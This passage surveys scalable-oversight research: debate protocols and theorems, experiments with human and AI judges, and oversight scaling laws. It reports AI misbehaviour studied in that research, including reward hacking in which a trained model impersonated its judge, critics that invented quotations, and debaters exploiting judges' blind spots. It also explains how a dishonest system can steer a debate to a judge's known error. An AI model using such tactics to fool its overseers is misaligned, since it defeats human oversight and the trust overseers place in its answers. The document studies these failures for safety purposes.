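In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game for training AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. One system's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie".

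"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two debaters recommend a holiday destination. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to decide the last disputed point, and doesn't need a list of everything good and bad about both places. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was already a good enough answer to Alaska.

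A short game shows why one line of argument can be enough. Two players take turns choosing left or right, and the game ends after three moves. The table gives the result for the player who goes first.

| First move | Opponent's reply | If the third move is left | If the third move is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Loss | Win |
| Left | Right | Loss | Loss |
| Right | Left | Win | Loss |
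| Right | Right | Loss | Win |

The first player can force a win by opening with right, because either reply leaves a winning third move. Opening with left fails, because the opponent can reply with right, and then both endings are losses.

In a debate, Alice answers yes and plays the first player's moves, while Bob answers no and plays the opponent's. If Alice plays well, she opens with right and wins whatever Bob does. The judge sees only one of the eight endings and doesn't need to understand strategy. If both endings in the last row were losses, Bob would reply with right and win, and his answer would be correct. The judge would still look at only one ending in a game of 40 such moves, which has about a trillion endings.

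Irving and colleagues show that for any question in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play leads to the right answer. This is because every such question can be turned into a game in which Alice has a move such that, for every reply by Bob, she has another move, and so on, ending in a position the judge accepts, if and only if the answer is yes. A judge who only checks a single system's answer can settle questions that have a short, checkable solution, like the factors of 8,633. When an opponent can reply, the judge can also settle claims about every possible reply, including claims that something does not exist.

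Debaters can also narrow a dispute about a long calculation by repeatedly halving the calculation. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The rules make her split her count, and she says four are below 8 and three are between 8 and 15. Bob challenges the second half. She says one is between 8 and 11 and two are between 12 and 15, and he challenges the second half again. She then says there is one in 12–13 and one in 14–15. He challenges the last pair, so she has to claim that 14 or 15 is prime, and he challenges the number she picks. The judge only has to add some small numbers and check whether that one number is prime. Four challenges reduced 16 numbers to one, and 200 challenges would reduce 2²⁰⁰ numbers to one.

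### Honest debaters with limited computing power

To challenge the right half, Bob had to know how many primes it contained. Counting primes is easy below 16 but infeasible below 2²⁰⁰. The PSPACE result assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real system has, and it doesn't cover cases where the honest debater can't work out the truth.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed "doubly-efficient" debates to solve this problem. The honest debater needs only polynomial computing power, not much more than it takes to answer the question, and wins even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant, however long the computation.

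These debates work from a transcript of the whole computation. In the simplest form, Alice writes out every step, Bob repeats the steps and points to one that doesn't follow, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can do this without searching for an answer because he repeats each step from what Alice has written down.

The main example is a long legal contract. Misplaced commas in contracts have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right. Paying an expert to read the whole contract each time a model drafts one would be far too expensive, but in a debate the expert reads only a few disputed sentences.

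For this to work, the debaters must be able to predict the expert's verdict on each sentence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that debaters learn to do this from pretraining and earlier debates. The verdicts can vary, because the protocols extend to judgements that involve chance. Chance was a serious problem in the original halving game. If Alice has to predict 20 coin tosses, she can say that they will all be heads. Heads is plausible for each toss, so Bob can't refute any single step, even though the whole sequence has a probability of about one in a million.

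Double efficiency requires that someone be able to write out a complete argument that a careful human could check. The judge then reaches the same conclusion as if they had read the whole argument. Debate leaves the judge with much less to read, but whether each step counts as correct still depends on the judge's own verdict.

### Errors that neither debater can find

Most people argue in outline and add detail only where someone objects. The halving game works the same way, but a dishonest debater can exploit it by building an argument that both sides know is wrong somewhere, although neither can find the error. Beth Barnes described this in 2020, after it arose in experiments, and it is now called the obfuscated arguments problem.

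Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain it with the example of a 600-digit number that is the product of two large random primes. Both debaters can quickly establish with a standard test that the number is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors.

Alice nevertheless claims that it is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but not which, so he has to guess. Alice divides the range he chooses into ten smaller ones, and he has to guess again. The square root has 300 digits, so if Bob guesses at random, he finds the factor about once in 10³⁰⁰ debates. In this case, different rules could let Bob present the prime test as evidence. But a debater may have good reason to distrust an argument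 but no such test to show the judge.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the trap because it would require Alice to write out 10³⁰⁰ divisions, which she can't do. But honest debaters have to write out their full arguments too. An AI programmer would have to document why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance, even if its opponent wanted to question only one function.

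### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate keeps the outline but no longer requires Bob to find the error. He only has to say how uncertain he is. It works as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward to the extent that his estimate agrees with her answer.
2. Alice splits the question into a few subclaims. Bob gives a probability for every combination of them being true or false.
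3. Alice says whether Bob's earlier estimate was too high or too low. If his new probabilities imply a different figure and she has the direction right, she earns the difference multiplied by the stake for that round. If she has the direction wrong, she pays it.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim, and the process repeats with a higher stake.
5. In the last round, a human verdict takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

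Bob pays whatever Alice earns. In the example of the 600-digit number, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each range is equally likely. His probabilities then imply that Alice's conclusion is certainly false, although he gives each subclaim only a 10% chance of being false. If Alice bets that he is too doubtful about one subclaim, she gains 0.1 times the stake nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 times the stake once in ten, so on average she earns nothing.

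Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove completeness and soundness for this game. Let s be the reward that Alice earns for a correct answer when Bob is honest. Completeness says that if Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable (a condition explained below), she can expect at least s whatever Bob does. Soundness says that for any strategy of Alice's there is a Bob who limits her average reward to

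s × (the share of questions she answers correctly) + η,

where η is a small number. If she is right 70% of the time, she earns at most about 0.7s, so training for reward should push her towards correct answers. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, and a smaller η requires more of it. The amount also depends on the number of subclaims per round, q, through a factor of 2^(3q). This is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

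### Stable and unstable arguments

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. The stakes in the game grow by a factor of ρ each round.

Suppose a drug counts as effective if more than half of 30 studies support it, and 20 do. The conclusion is overturned only if at least five of those 20 are wrong. If each is wrong with probability ε, the expected number of wrong ones is 20ε, so the probability of five or more is at most 20ε/5, or 4ε. The argument is therefore 4-stable. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance of being overturned.

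Now suppose a conclusion depends on all ten of its subclaims being true. If each has a 5% chance of being false, the conclusion can be wrong up to 50% of the time, a limit it reaches if no two subclaims are ever false at the same time. Here ρ is 10.

A dishonest Bob can exploit this. Suppose the stakes grow fourfold each round, Alice's answer is true, and an honest Bob would let her earn 1 point for it at the start. Bob instead says that her answer is certainly false. To stay consistent, he gives each of her ten subclaims a 10% chance of being false. She picks one and splits it into ten more, and he gives each of those a 1% chance. In the next round he tells the truth. Alice has caught him in a contradiction of only one percentage point, which earns her 0.64 points at a stake of 64. By lying, Bob gives up 0.64 points instead of 1. With five such layers instead of two, Alice would earn only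 0.04 points.

Tenfold growth would prevent this, since the same contradiction would then earn her 10 points. But it would also shrink the reward for a correct answer relative to the final stake. In a five-layer debate, that reward would be a millionth of the final stake, compared with about 1/4,000 when stakes grow fourfold. Differences that small are hard to detect in training.

Soundness doesn't require stability, so when Alice's argument is delicate, the protocol fails to reward a true answer but still doesn't reward a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this limitation acceptable where the evidence consists of fuzzy human judgements. For mathematical subclaims, which often depend on every step, they suggest proofs that a machine can check. The first version of the theorem, from 2025, was wrong because it misdefined stability. The July 2026 revision corrects the definition.

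Even for stable arguments, the theorem's conditions are strict. With five layers and a ρ of 4, it guarantees that Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly only if her argument is unstable on no more than about 2.4 questions in a million, and there are no more than that on which she can't answer all the subclaims.

### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits that a judge has to read, including bits of the question. Suppose the disputed computation has a million steps, each combining two bits into one. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one that is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to find out which step Bob means, then three more for that step's two inputs and result.

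For every question that debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. The judge can't read many fewer than that. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge has to read at least 20 bits, and choosing at random which bits to read lowers that minimum by at most three.

These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never misreads. A judge who misread one bit in a hundred would read all 23 bits correctly only 79% of the time. Reading less saves time but makes the verdict depend more on each bit the judge reads.

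### Questioning a single model

Debate needs two systems of similar ability, one of which has an incentive to tell the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that this is realistic and ask when one system is enough. One system is not always enough if the computation relies on human judgements. For example, when the result depends on a million judgements all being right, a verifier with a single prover has to check every one.

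Chen and colleagues show that one prover is enough if the result is robust, meaning it stays the same when a small share of the judgements are wrong. In one version, the prover lists every question it would ask a human, with the answers, and sends a short digital fingerprint of the list so it can't change the list later. It then gives a cryptographic proof that these answers lead to the claimed result. The verifier picks entries at random and asks a human about them.

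If the result still holds when 1% of the answers are wrong, the verifier checks 200 entries, however long the list is. A list with more than 1% wrong answers has at most a 13% chance of passing, and checking 600 entries lowers this to about 0.2%. A second method needs only one query, but it requires the answers to follow a low-degree polynomial. Human judgements of danger probably can't be put in that form, although a database can.

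Robustness is a natural requirement when a result summarises many opinions. Chen and colleagues argue that a result that changes with a few human slips wouldn't mean much, and that asking several people can make results more robust. But a result isn't robust when it depends on a single detail, such as a comma that can ruin a contract or one lethal step in a plan of a thousand steps.

In that work, human judgements define what is correct and a computer program does the verifying. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* deals with a person who questions one model and may slip while checking its answers. If a false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability q, and the person performs the check correctly with probability c, the false claim passes with a probability of at most

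1 − c(1 − q).

The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it once the product of these bounds falls below a chosen limit. The limit holds for any strategy the model uses, even if it adapts its answers to earlier questions. The person can also reject a true claim, because each extra check gives the model another chance to answer badly and the person another chance to make a mistake.

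Freivalds' test works well under these conditions. If a person runs the test five times and performs each run correctly about 99% of the time, a wrong matrix product passes at most 3.3% of the time and a right one passes at least 91% of the time. A person who multiplied the matrices directly and succeeded 94% of the time could accept a wrong product 6% of the time. The 99% and 94% figures are assumptions, as nobody has measured how reliably people do either task.

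The method does badly when an error is rare and local. Suppose a conference schedule must meet 100 requirements and violates one. A random check lands on the violated requirement 1% of the time. If the person checking is 90% reliable, a schedule must pass 332 checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad one below 5%. The guaranteed chance that a good schedule passes all 332 is less than one in a quadrillion. Checking each of the 100 requirements once would be far better.

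An opponent who wanted to win would name the violated requirement. A second debater therefore helps by searching for the error, which is most useful when there is only one.

### What the judge still has to get right

All these protocols end with a small step that someone has to judge. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow their disagreement to one inference, and the judge may be able to see that it follows without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues expect readers to be uneasy about this, since a step can look logical and still contain a hidden flaw.

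A liar can fool a judge who is right about almost everything, in every debate, by choosing where the debate ends. Suppose Alice and Bob count the primes below 64, and the judge wrongly believes that 51 is prime. There are 18 primes, but Alice says 19 and places the extra one at 51. Each time the range is halved, Bob correctly challenges the half containing 51. The debate ends at 51 and Alice wins, even though the judge would have been right about all 63 other numbers. Repeating the debate would correct a random error, but if the judge consistently believes that 51 is prime, Alice wins every time.

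The rules could let Bob add that 51 is 3 × 17, and most judges would then change their minds. Other mistaken beliefs are harder to correct, because people tend to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. Irving and colleagues suggest choosing and training better judges, finding out which questions people can't judge reliably, and using several judges, though this last step won't help if all the judges share the mistaken belief.

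The rules of a debate can also give liars an advantage. In a small experiment, Irving and colleagues had two programs debate the identity of a handwritten digit by revealing six of its pixels to a classifier. The classifier was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when it saw random pixels. The lies that still succeeded were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. The programs could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so the honest one could not show the blank space that proved a digit was not an 8.

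Debate also needs evidence that the debaters can't fake. If a coin lands out of sight and neither debater can reveal it, a debate about whether it came up heads is useless.

The theorems don't remove this dependence on the judge. The work on doubly-efficient and prover-estimator debate treats human judgement at the last step as true by definition. If the judge calls a dangerous valve safe, a debate that works perfectly reaches the same verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as a problem for future protocols.

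### Whether training finds honest play

The theorems assume players that have already learned to play well, and training may not produce them. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both systems learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then one starts lying again and beats the other. Training against older versions of the opponent sometimes prevents this. A system might also manipulate the judge or hack the game so that both players win. Short statements make manipulation harder, and the opponent can win by pointing it out, but it has no reason to if both players win anyway.

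The proof for prover-estimator debate shows that a suitable Bob exists, but its procedure for constructing him needs the true answers at every step, which would take exponential computing power to obtain. Ordinary training has to find an equally good Bob without those answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several updates to Bob for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against an opponent who has adapted to her current strategy.

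Human judges may not be involved after training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that users keep running the debate without human feedback and trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects. Irving and colleagues would allow Alice to answer without a debate. In both cases, safety depends on whether the behaviour learned in training carries over to new questions.

### From true answers to safe actions

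If its assumptions hold, debate lets a judge correctly assess answers they could not have found, backed by arguments they could not have read in full or searched for errors themselves. The judge must still be able to judge the final step. Of an overseer's four jobs, debate replaces acting and comparing whole answers with checking one small step. It makes recognising danger easier only if the debaters can break the danger down into steps that the judge understands.

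A true answer can also leave out what matters. For example, "yes" may be a true answer to "Will opening the drain valve clean the tank?" even if the tank then explodes. Irving and colleagues instruct the judge to reward the most useful true statement, which helps because an opponent can win by mentioning the explosion. This works only if the opponent knows about the explosion and the judge sees why it matters more than a clean tank.

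If nobody knows what the valve will do, the best possible debate ends with both sides admitting it. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and shows that the ignorance is justified. That result is honest, but someone still has to decide how to run the plant in the meantime.

Rare errors also matter more when a system takes actions. Irving and colleagues propose a separate debate for each action, since each action depends on the result of the one before. If 95% of the answers are correct, a system that takes 10,000 actions acts on about 500 wrong answers. A mistake that would slightly reduce the reward in training may be irreversible in a chemical plant.

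The reward in prover-estimator debate depends on how often Alice is right, so rare disasters barely affect it, just as they barely affect a student's average accuracy. To bound the risk of catastrophe, a designer would need a separate limit on how often the system approves lethal actions, and evidence that the judge recognises such an action when a debate ends on one.

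## Measuring how oversight holds up as the capability gap grows

The debate theorems assume the judge gets the last step right. Only experiments can show how often real judges reach the right verdict about a system that knows more than they do.

To score a judge, experimenters need to know the right answer, so they pick questions that they can answer and the judge can't. The judge lacks either information, such as a document the AI system has read, or the skill to solve the problem. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of this kind. People who answered hard questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant did much better than the assistant alone or people without it.

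Most later experiments offer the judge two answers, so a random guess is right half the time. They compare debate with two simpler arrangements: direct answering, in which the judge gets no help, and consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The experimenters usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that ordinary use of a chatbot has the same structure as consultancy.

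### Judges who haven't read the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about science fiction stories they had not read. The experts, mostly members of New York University's debate team, could read the story and show the judge short verified quotes from it. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Some questions were flawed, so the researchers estimated the best achievable accuracy at about 92.5%.

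When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were no more accurate with debate (78%) than with consultancy (80%). GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. When it acted as a consultant, judges chose the right answer 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong one, but only 74% of the time if it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time. An oversight method can therefore appear to work only because the system it oversees is bad at deception.

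*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stories from the same collection with more persuasive AI debaters. Each debater wrote 16 versions of an argument, and another model picked the most convincing one. This time, debate helped both human and AI judges.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
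| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, and less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. That is encouraging for debate, since future systems will probably be more persuasive. But the result depends on the verified quotes. Khan and colleagues note that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which its answer was right.

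### Judges who can see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether the gains from debate persist when nothing is hidden from the judge. Several AI models, most of them weaker than the debaters, judged debates on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

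Debate compared less favourably with direct answering. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, debate helped all but the weakest judge, though giving the judge the article helped more. On text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear gain, and the weakest judge did worse than it had alone.

Kenton and colleagues also studied cases where the consultant argued for the answer it believed. Judges were about as likely to accept that answer when it was wrong as when it was right. In debates, they caught far more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones.

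More recent experiments help explain these mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solves a programming or logic problem, a critic argues that the solution is right or wrong, and a weaker judge decides. Judges are scored out of 100, with equal weight given to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The table shows how many more points they scored when they heard the critic than when they heard only the solver's defence.

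| Solver and critic | Judge | Problems each can solve alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | 1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 |

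The size of the ability gap didn't predict how much debate helped. Debate helped across the widest gap, 50 percentage points, but failed across gaps of 9 and 13 points. In the three pairs where it helped, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the gpt-oss pair, neither was true. The judge had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a critic, an assessor can measure whether it is better than the judge at identifying correct solutions and whether the judge checks what it says. A single critique worked as well as a full debate with rebuttals.

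The evidence on human judges has improved too. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a 2025 experiment on COVID-19, found that debate made judges more accurate than consultancy did, whether they began with mainstream or sceptical views. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The debaters' only advantage over the judges was greater knowledge, as they had no hidden document. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy produced no improvement.

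Debate therefore moved people towards the truth, but they were still only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. A weighted vote among several people reached 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Discussion among similar judges sometimes made results worse, because a lone dissenter gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. In more varied panels, the pattern reversed.

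### Training a system against its judge

The models in these experiments argued because they were prompted to. Training is a harder test because it rewards a model for whatever convinces the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model on competition mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker model, which was not updated during training, accepted its answers.

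Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained text that impersonated the judge or another participant. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

The judge stayed reliable for much longer when a critic gained whatever reward the solver lost. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Without the critic it peaked at 72.6%, while a model trained on correct answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between those two figures, by the measure used for weak-to-strong training. Sustaining the accuracy matters more than raising its peak by two points, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

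This worked only because the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. Without the limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and almost always won. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge believed them, though letting the solver reply restored much of the lost accuracy. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters.

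### Elo scores for the overseer and the overseen

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how oversight changes as the gap grows. They had AI models play games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent, and gave each model one score as an overseer and another as an opponent. The scores use the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's score is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

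1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

If the scores are equal, the overseer wins 50% of the time. If the opponent is 400 points ahead, the exponent is 1 and the overseer wins 1 time in 11, or about 9%.

These scores measure skill at one game. To relate them to general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They propose that skill plotted against general ability forms a curve with two plateaus. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all, so small improvements don't help. Above that level, skill rises in a straight line until the model plays as well as anyone can, and then it levels off. The curve fitted a simple game in which players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a running total and the one who reaches 21 wins. More general ability doesn't help a model at this game once it has found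 the winning strategy.

They then studied four games meant to resemble oversight. The last column gives their estimate of the overseer's success when the opponent is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Who gains more from general ability | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer in a group | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the true answer | Overseer | 51.7% |
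| Backdoor code | Find a flaw planted in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Overseer | 9.4% |

A success rate of 51.7% in Debate means that the judge has almost no ability to find the truth, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Debate's large lead over the other games therefore makes it look safer than it is.

All four figures are extrapolations, because the models that Engels and colleagues list in their summary of the work have general ratings from 1103 to 1377, a span of 274 points. The estimates also assume that skill rises in a straight line without reaching the upper plateau. If the overseer reached it first, it would stop improving while its opponent continued to improve.

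### Chains of overseers

The figures in the table already account for chains, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which is then trusted to oversee an even stronger one. A chain works only if every step succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose a point of general ability is worth a point of skill at the game, and an overseer is 400 points better at the game than an equally capable opponent. The target system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, which puts it 400 points ahead at the game. The first overseer has a 9% chance of success overseeing it directly. With one intermediate model halfway up, each step is an even match, so both steps succeed 25% of the time. With four steps, each overseer has a 200-point advantage and wins 76% of the time, so all four succeed 33% of the time.

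Adding still more steps lowers the success rate, to 27% with eight steps and 9% with twenty. No overseer in this example can have more than a 400-point advantage, however small the steps are. An overseer with that advantage still loses 1 time in 11, and the risk accumulates across steps. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best if overseers have no advantage over equally capable opponents.

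They calculated the results for chains from games between pairs of models, without running a chain. The calculation treats steps as independent and assumes that a model becomes fully trustworthy once its overseer has won. In practice, a flaw that one overseer misses may make the next overseer worse, as in repeated distillation. Even under these assumptions, they find that success falls quickly towards zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, except in debate, where it levels off near 50%, the same as chance.

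Other industries accept much smaller risks. Engels and colleagues cite US limits of one fatality per 100,000 flight hours for aircraft and one damaged core per 10,000 years of nuclear reactor operation. If a chain worked 99% of the time and developers had to repeat it for each new generation of models, a failure would be more likely than not by the 69th generation.

### Why a success rate is not a bound

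A success rate averages over the questions in the test, but a dishonest system can choose where to lie, as Alice did with the judge who believed that 51 is prime. A judge who scores 84% could be wrong on every case such a system picks. A guarantee would require a bound on the judge's errors in the cases a dishonest system would choose, and adding more questions of the same kind to the benchmark can't provide one.

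Even the average error rate is hard to estimate precisely enough when the stakes are high. Michael and colleagues collected 154 debates between human experts. If the judges had made no mistakes, that result would show with 95% confidence only that they err less than about 2% of the time on such questions.

The opponents may also have been too weak. Khan and colleagues used models that developers had already trained to be honest, and Engels and colleagues got models to deceive by asking them to. Michael and colleagues accept that their debaters may have missed dishonest strategies that would beat any honest reply. In the mathematics experiment at Google DeepMind, the same judge became much less reliable when the opponent changed.

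A gap in information is also easier to close than a gap in ability. A judge who hasn't read a story can still understand a quote from it, and one well-chosen quote may settle the question, but a judge who can't follow a proof gains little from seeing more of it. Debate helped most consistently in the experiments that hid the story from the judge, and its results are more mixed when the judge can see everything. An assessor whose overseer lacks skill rather than information should therefore give little weight to the 84% and 88% figures from the story experiments.

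These experiments also test a different procedure from the one in the theorems. Khan and colleagues' judges read the whole debate, whereas the judge in the theorems checks one small step, so the experimental scores neither confirm nor refute the theorems. Experiments could instead test the theorems' premises, for instance by measuring how often judges are right about the kinds of step on which debates end. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* proposes measuring how much better an AI system scores by telling the truth than by deceiving, which can be done for debate and other oversight procedures.

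Some researchers try to turn measurements into guarantees. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines methods for making agents cautious with conformal techniques, which use past cases to set a threshold that keeps errors below a chosen rate. Standard conformal techniques assume that new cases resemble past ones, and a system that looks for its overseer's weak points would violate that assumption.

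### Oversight as a matter of degree and cost

The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that the number of actions AI systems take will be a more common problem than actions no human could ever understand, which people think about too much. A person could assess each action given enough time, but nobody will have enough time to assess them all. The first dangerous systems may not be much smarter than people, so a developer that spent its whole budget on checking one action would probably discover what was wrong with it.

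On this view, a method is useful if it gives better oversight for the same money. A company with 1,000 hours of reviewers' time and 100,000 code changes to check has 36 seconds for each change. A critic that points to the most suspicious line lets the reviewer use those seconds to check it, even if the critic is sometimes wrong. The essay also suggests that more capable models may learn from fewer examples, so developers could check each example much more carefully.

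An overseer with a low success rate can also be useful if the system makes repeated attempts at sabotage. If the overseer catches only 10% of attempts, and each catch is independent of the others, it has an 88% chance of catching at least one of the first 20. Developers could then stop using the system. This helps with small thefts or planted bugs, but not if the first successful attempt is a catastrophe.

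A fallible judge is more useful still if its confidence tracks its accuracy. When Khan and colleagues excluded verdicts in which people were less than 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained, and 94% of those verdicts were right. If experts settled the other 35% without error, overall accuracy would rise from 88% to about 96%. The remaining 4% would be confident mistakes that no expert reviews. This arrangement would therefore suit a system whose errors someone can later correct, but if errors could be fatal, the assessor would also need to know which cases fall in that 4%.

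## Resting safety on a default action, a specification or a proof

An overseer's mistakes matter less if the system's safety doesn't depend on the overseer's verdict. If a chemical plant shuts down whenever a sensor fails, the operator doesn't have to understand the failure. Safety then depends on the shutdown, so an assessor has to ask how anyone knows that shutting down is safe.

### Doing nothing in unfamiliar situations

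In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that has no mentor to ask but can always abstain, which means doing nothing. The agent starts with a policy that works well on familiar inputs, and at each step it either follows that policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns a reward of 0, while following the policy earns at most 1 and can lose any amount.

In the model, one input is completely familiar, and any other input's unfamiliarity is its distance from that one. The policy earns a positive reward at the familiar input, and the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. At distance d, its reward is therefore greater than −Ld.

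For a run of T steps, the agent always abstains beyond a distance of about ln T. Within that distance, it divides the space into small cells and tries the policy in each one. Once it finds that the policy does harm in a cell, it abstains there from then on. In a run of a million steps, that distance is about 14, so if L is 1, the harm from any single step can't be much more than 14.

Regret here compares the agent with one that always makes the better choice. For inputs described by n numbers, Liaw and Plaut prove that expected regret grows no faster than

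T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(an input lies beyond ln T),

ignoring constants. If the inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, average regret per step goes to zero. The bound is loose, however. With a single number as input and the constants set to 1, it guarantees nothing until T reaches about 25 million.

Caution can't help if every input is far from what the agent knows. Suppose every input lies at distance T, where the policy might earn 1 or lose LT − 1. Always abstaining gives up a total of T over T rounds if the policy is good, but trying the policy even once loses LT − 1 if it is bad. This is the heaven-or-hell puzzle with the added option of abstaining, but an agent that always abstains never does anything useful.

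Plaut's mentor-assisted agent becomes stricter when it has a longer run ahead, whereas the abstaining agent becomes bolder, because it has time to make up a loss that would ruin a short run. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that every error in their model can be repaired if the run is long enough. The model therefore suits financial losses better than deaths.

Safety in this model depends on the assumption that abstaining does no harm. That is plausible for a drain valve that can stay shut, but false for an agent that controls the cooling of a running reaction, where doing nothing may cause an explosion.

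### Catching the learner before it falls

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) describes an automatic instructor that has no information about how to do the task or how the environment works. It has a set of reset controllers, each with a list of trigger states. When the learner enters one of these states, the controller takes over and moves it to a safe state. The instructor only chooses which controller to use at each stage so that the learner improves quickly.

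The learner stays safe throughout training if the trigger states include every unsafe state and no single step leads from a non-trigger state to an unsafe one. A second result covers the agent after training, when the controllers have been removed. For example, if the finished agent may fail at most ten times in 1,000 runs, the instructor can require that, with the controllers still in place, it needs no more than eight rescues and fails no more than twice per 1,000 runs. Even if every rescue would otherwise have been a failure, the total is at most ten.

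The instructor can be ignorant because the engineers who built the controllers had to know where the danger begins and how to get away from it. Turchetta and colleagues say that this may take only approximate, local knowledge of how the environment behaves, much less than a full model. They cite aircraft stall prevention as a real system that comes close to meeting the condition. In tests where the controllers couldn't guarantee complete safety, training was still about a thousand times safer than with existing methods.

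### Letting the agent decide when to ask

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an agent and a human who make simultaneous choices at every step. The agent either acts or asks, and the human either trusts it or oversees it. The human can change the action or switch the agent off only if the agent asks and the human oversees.

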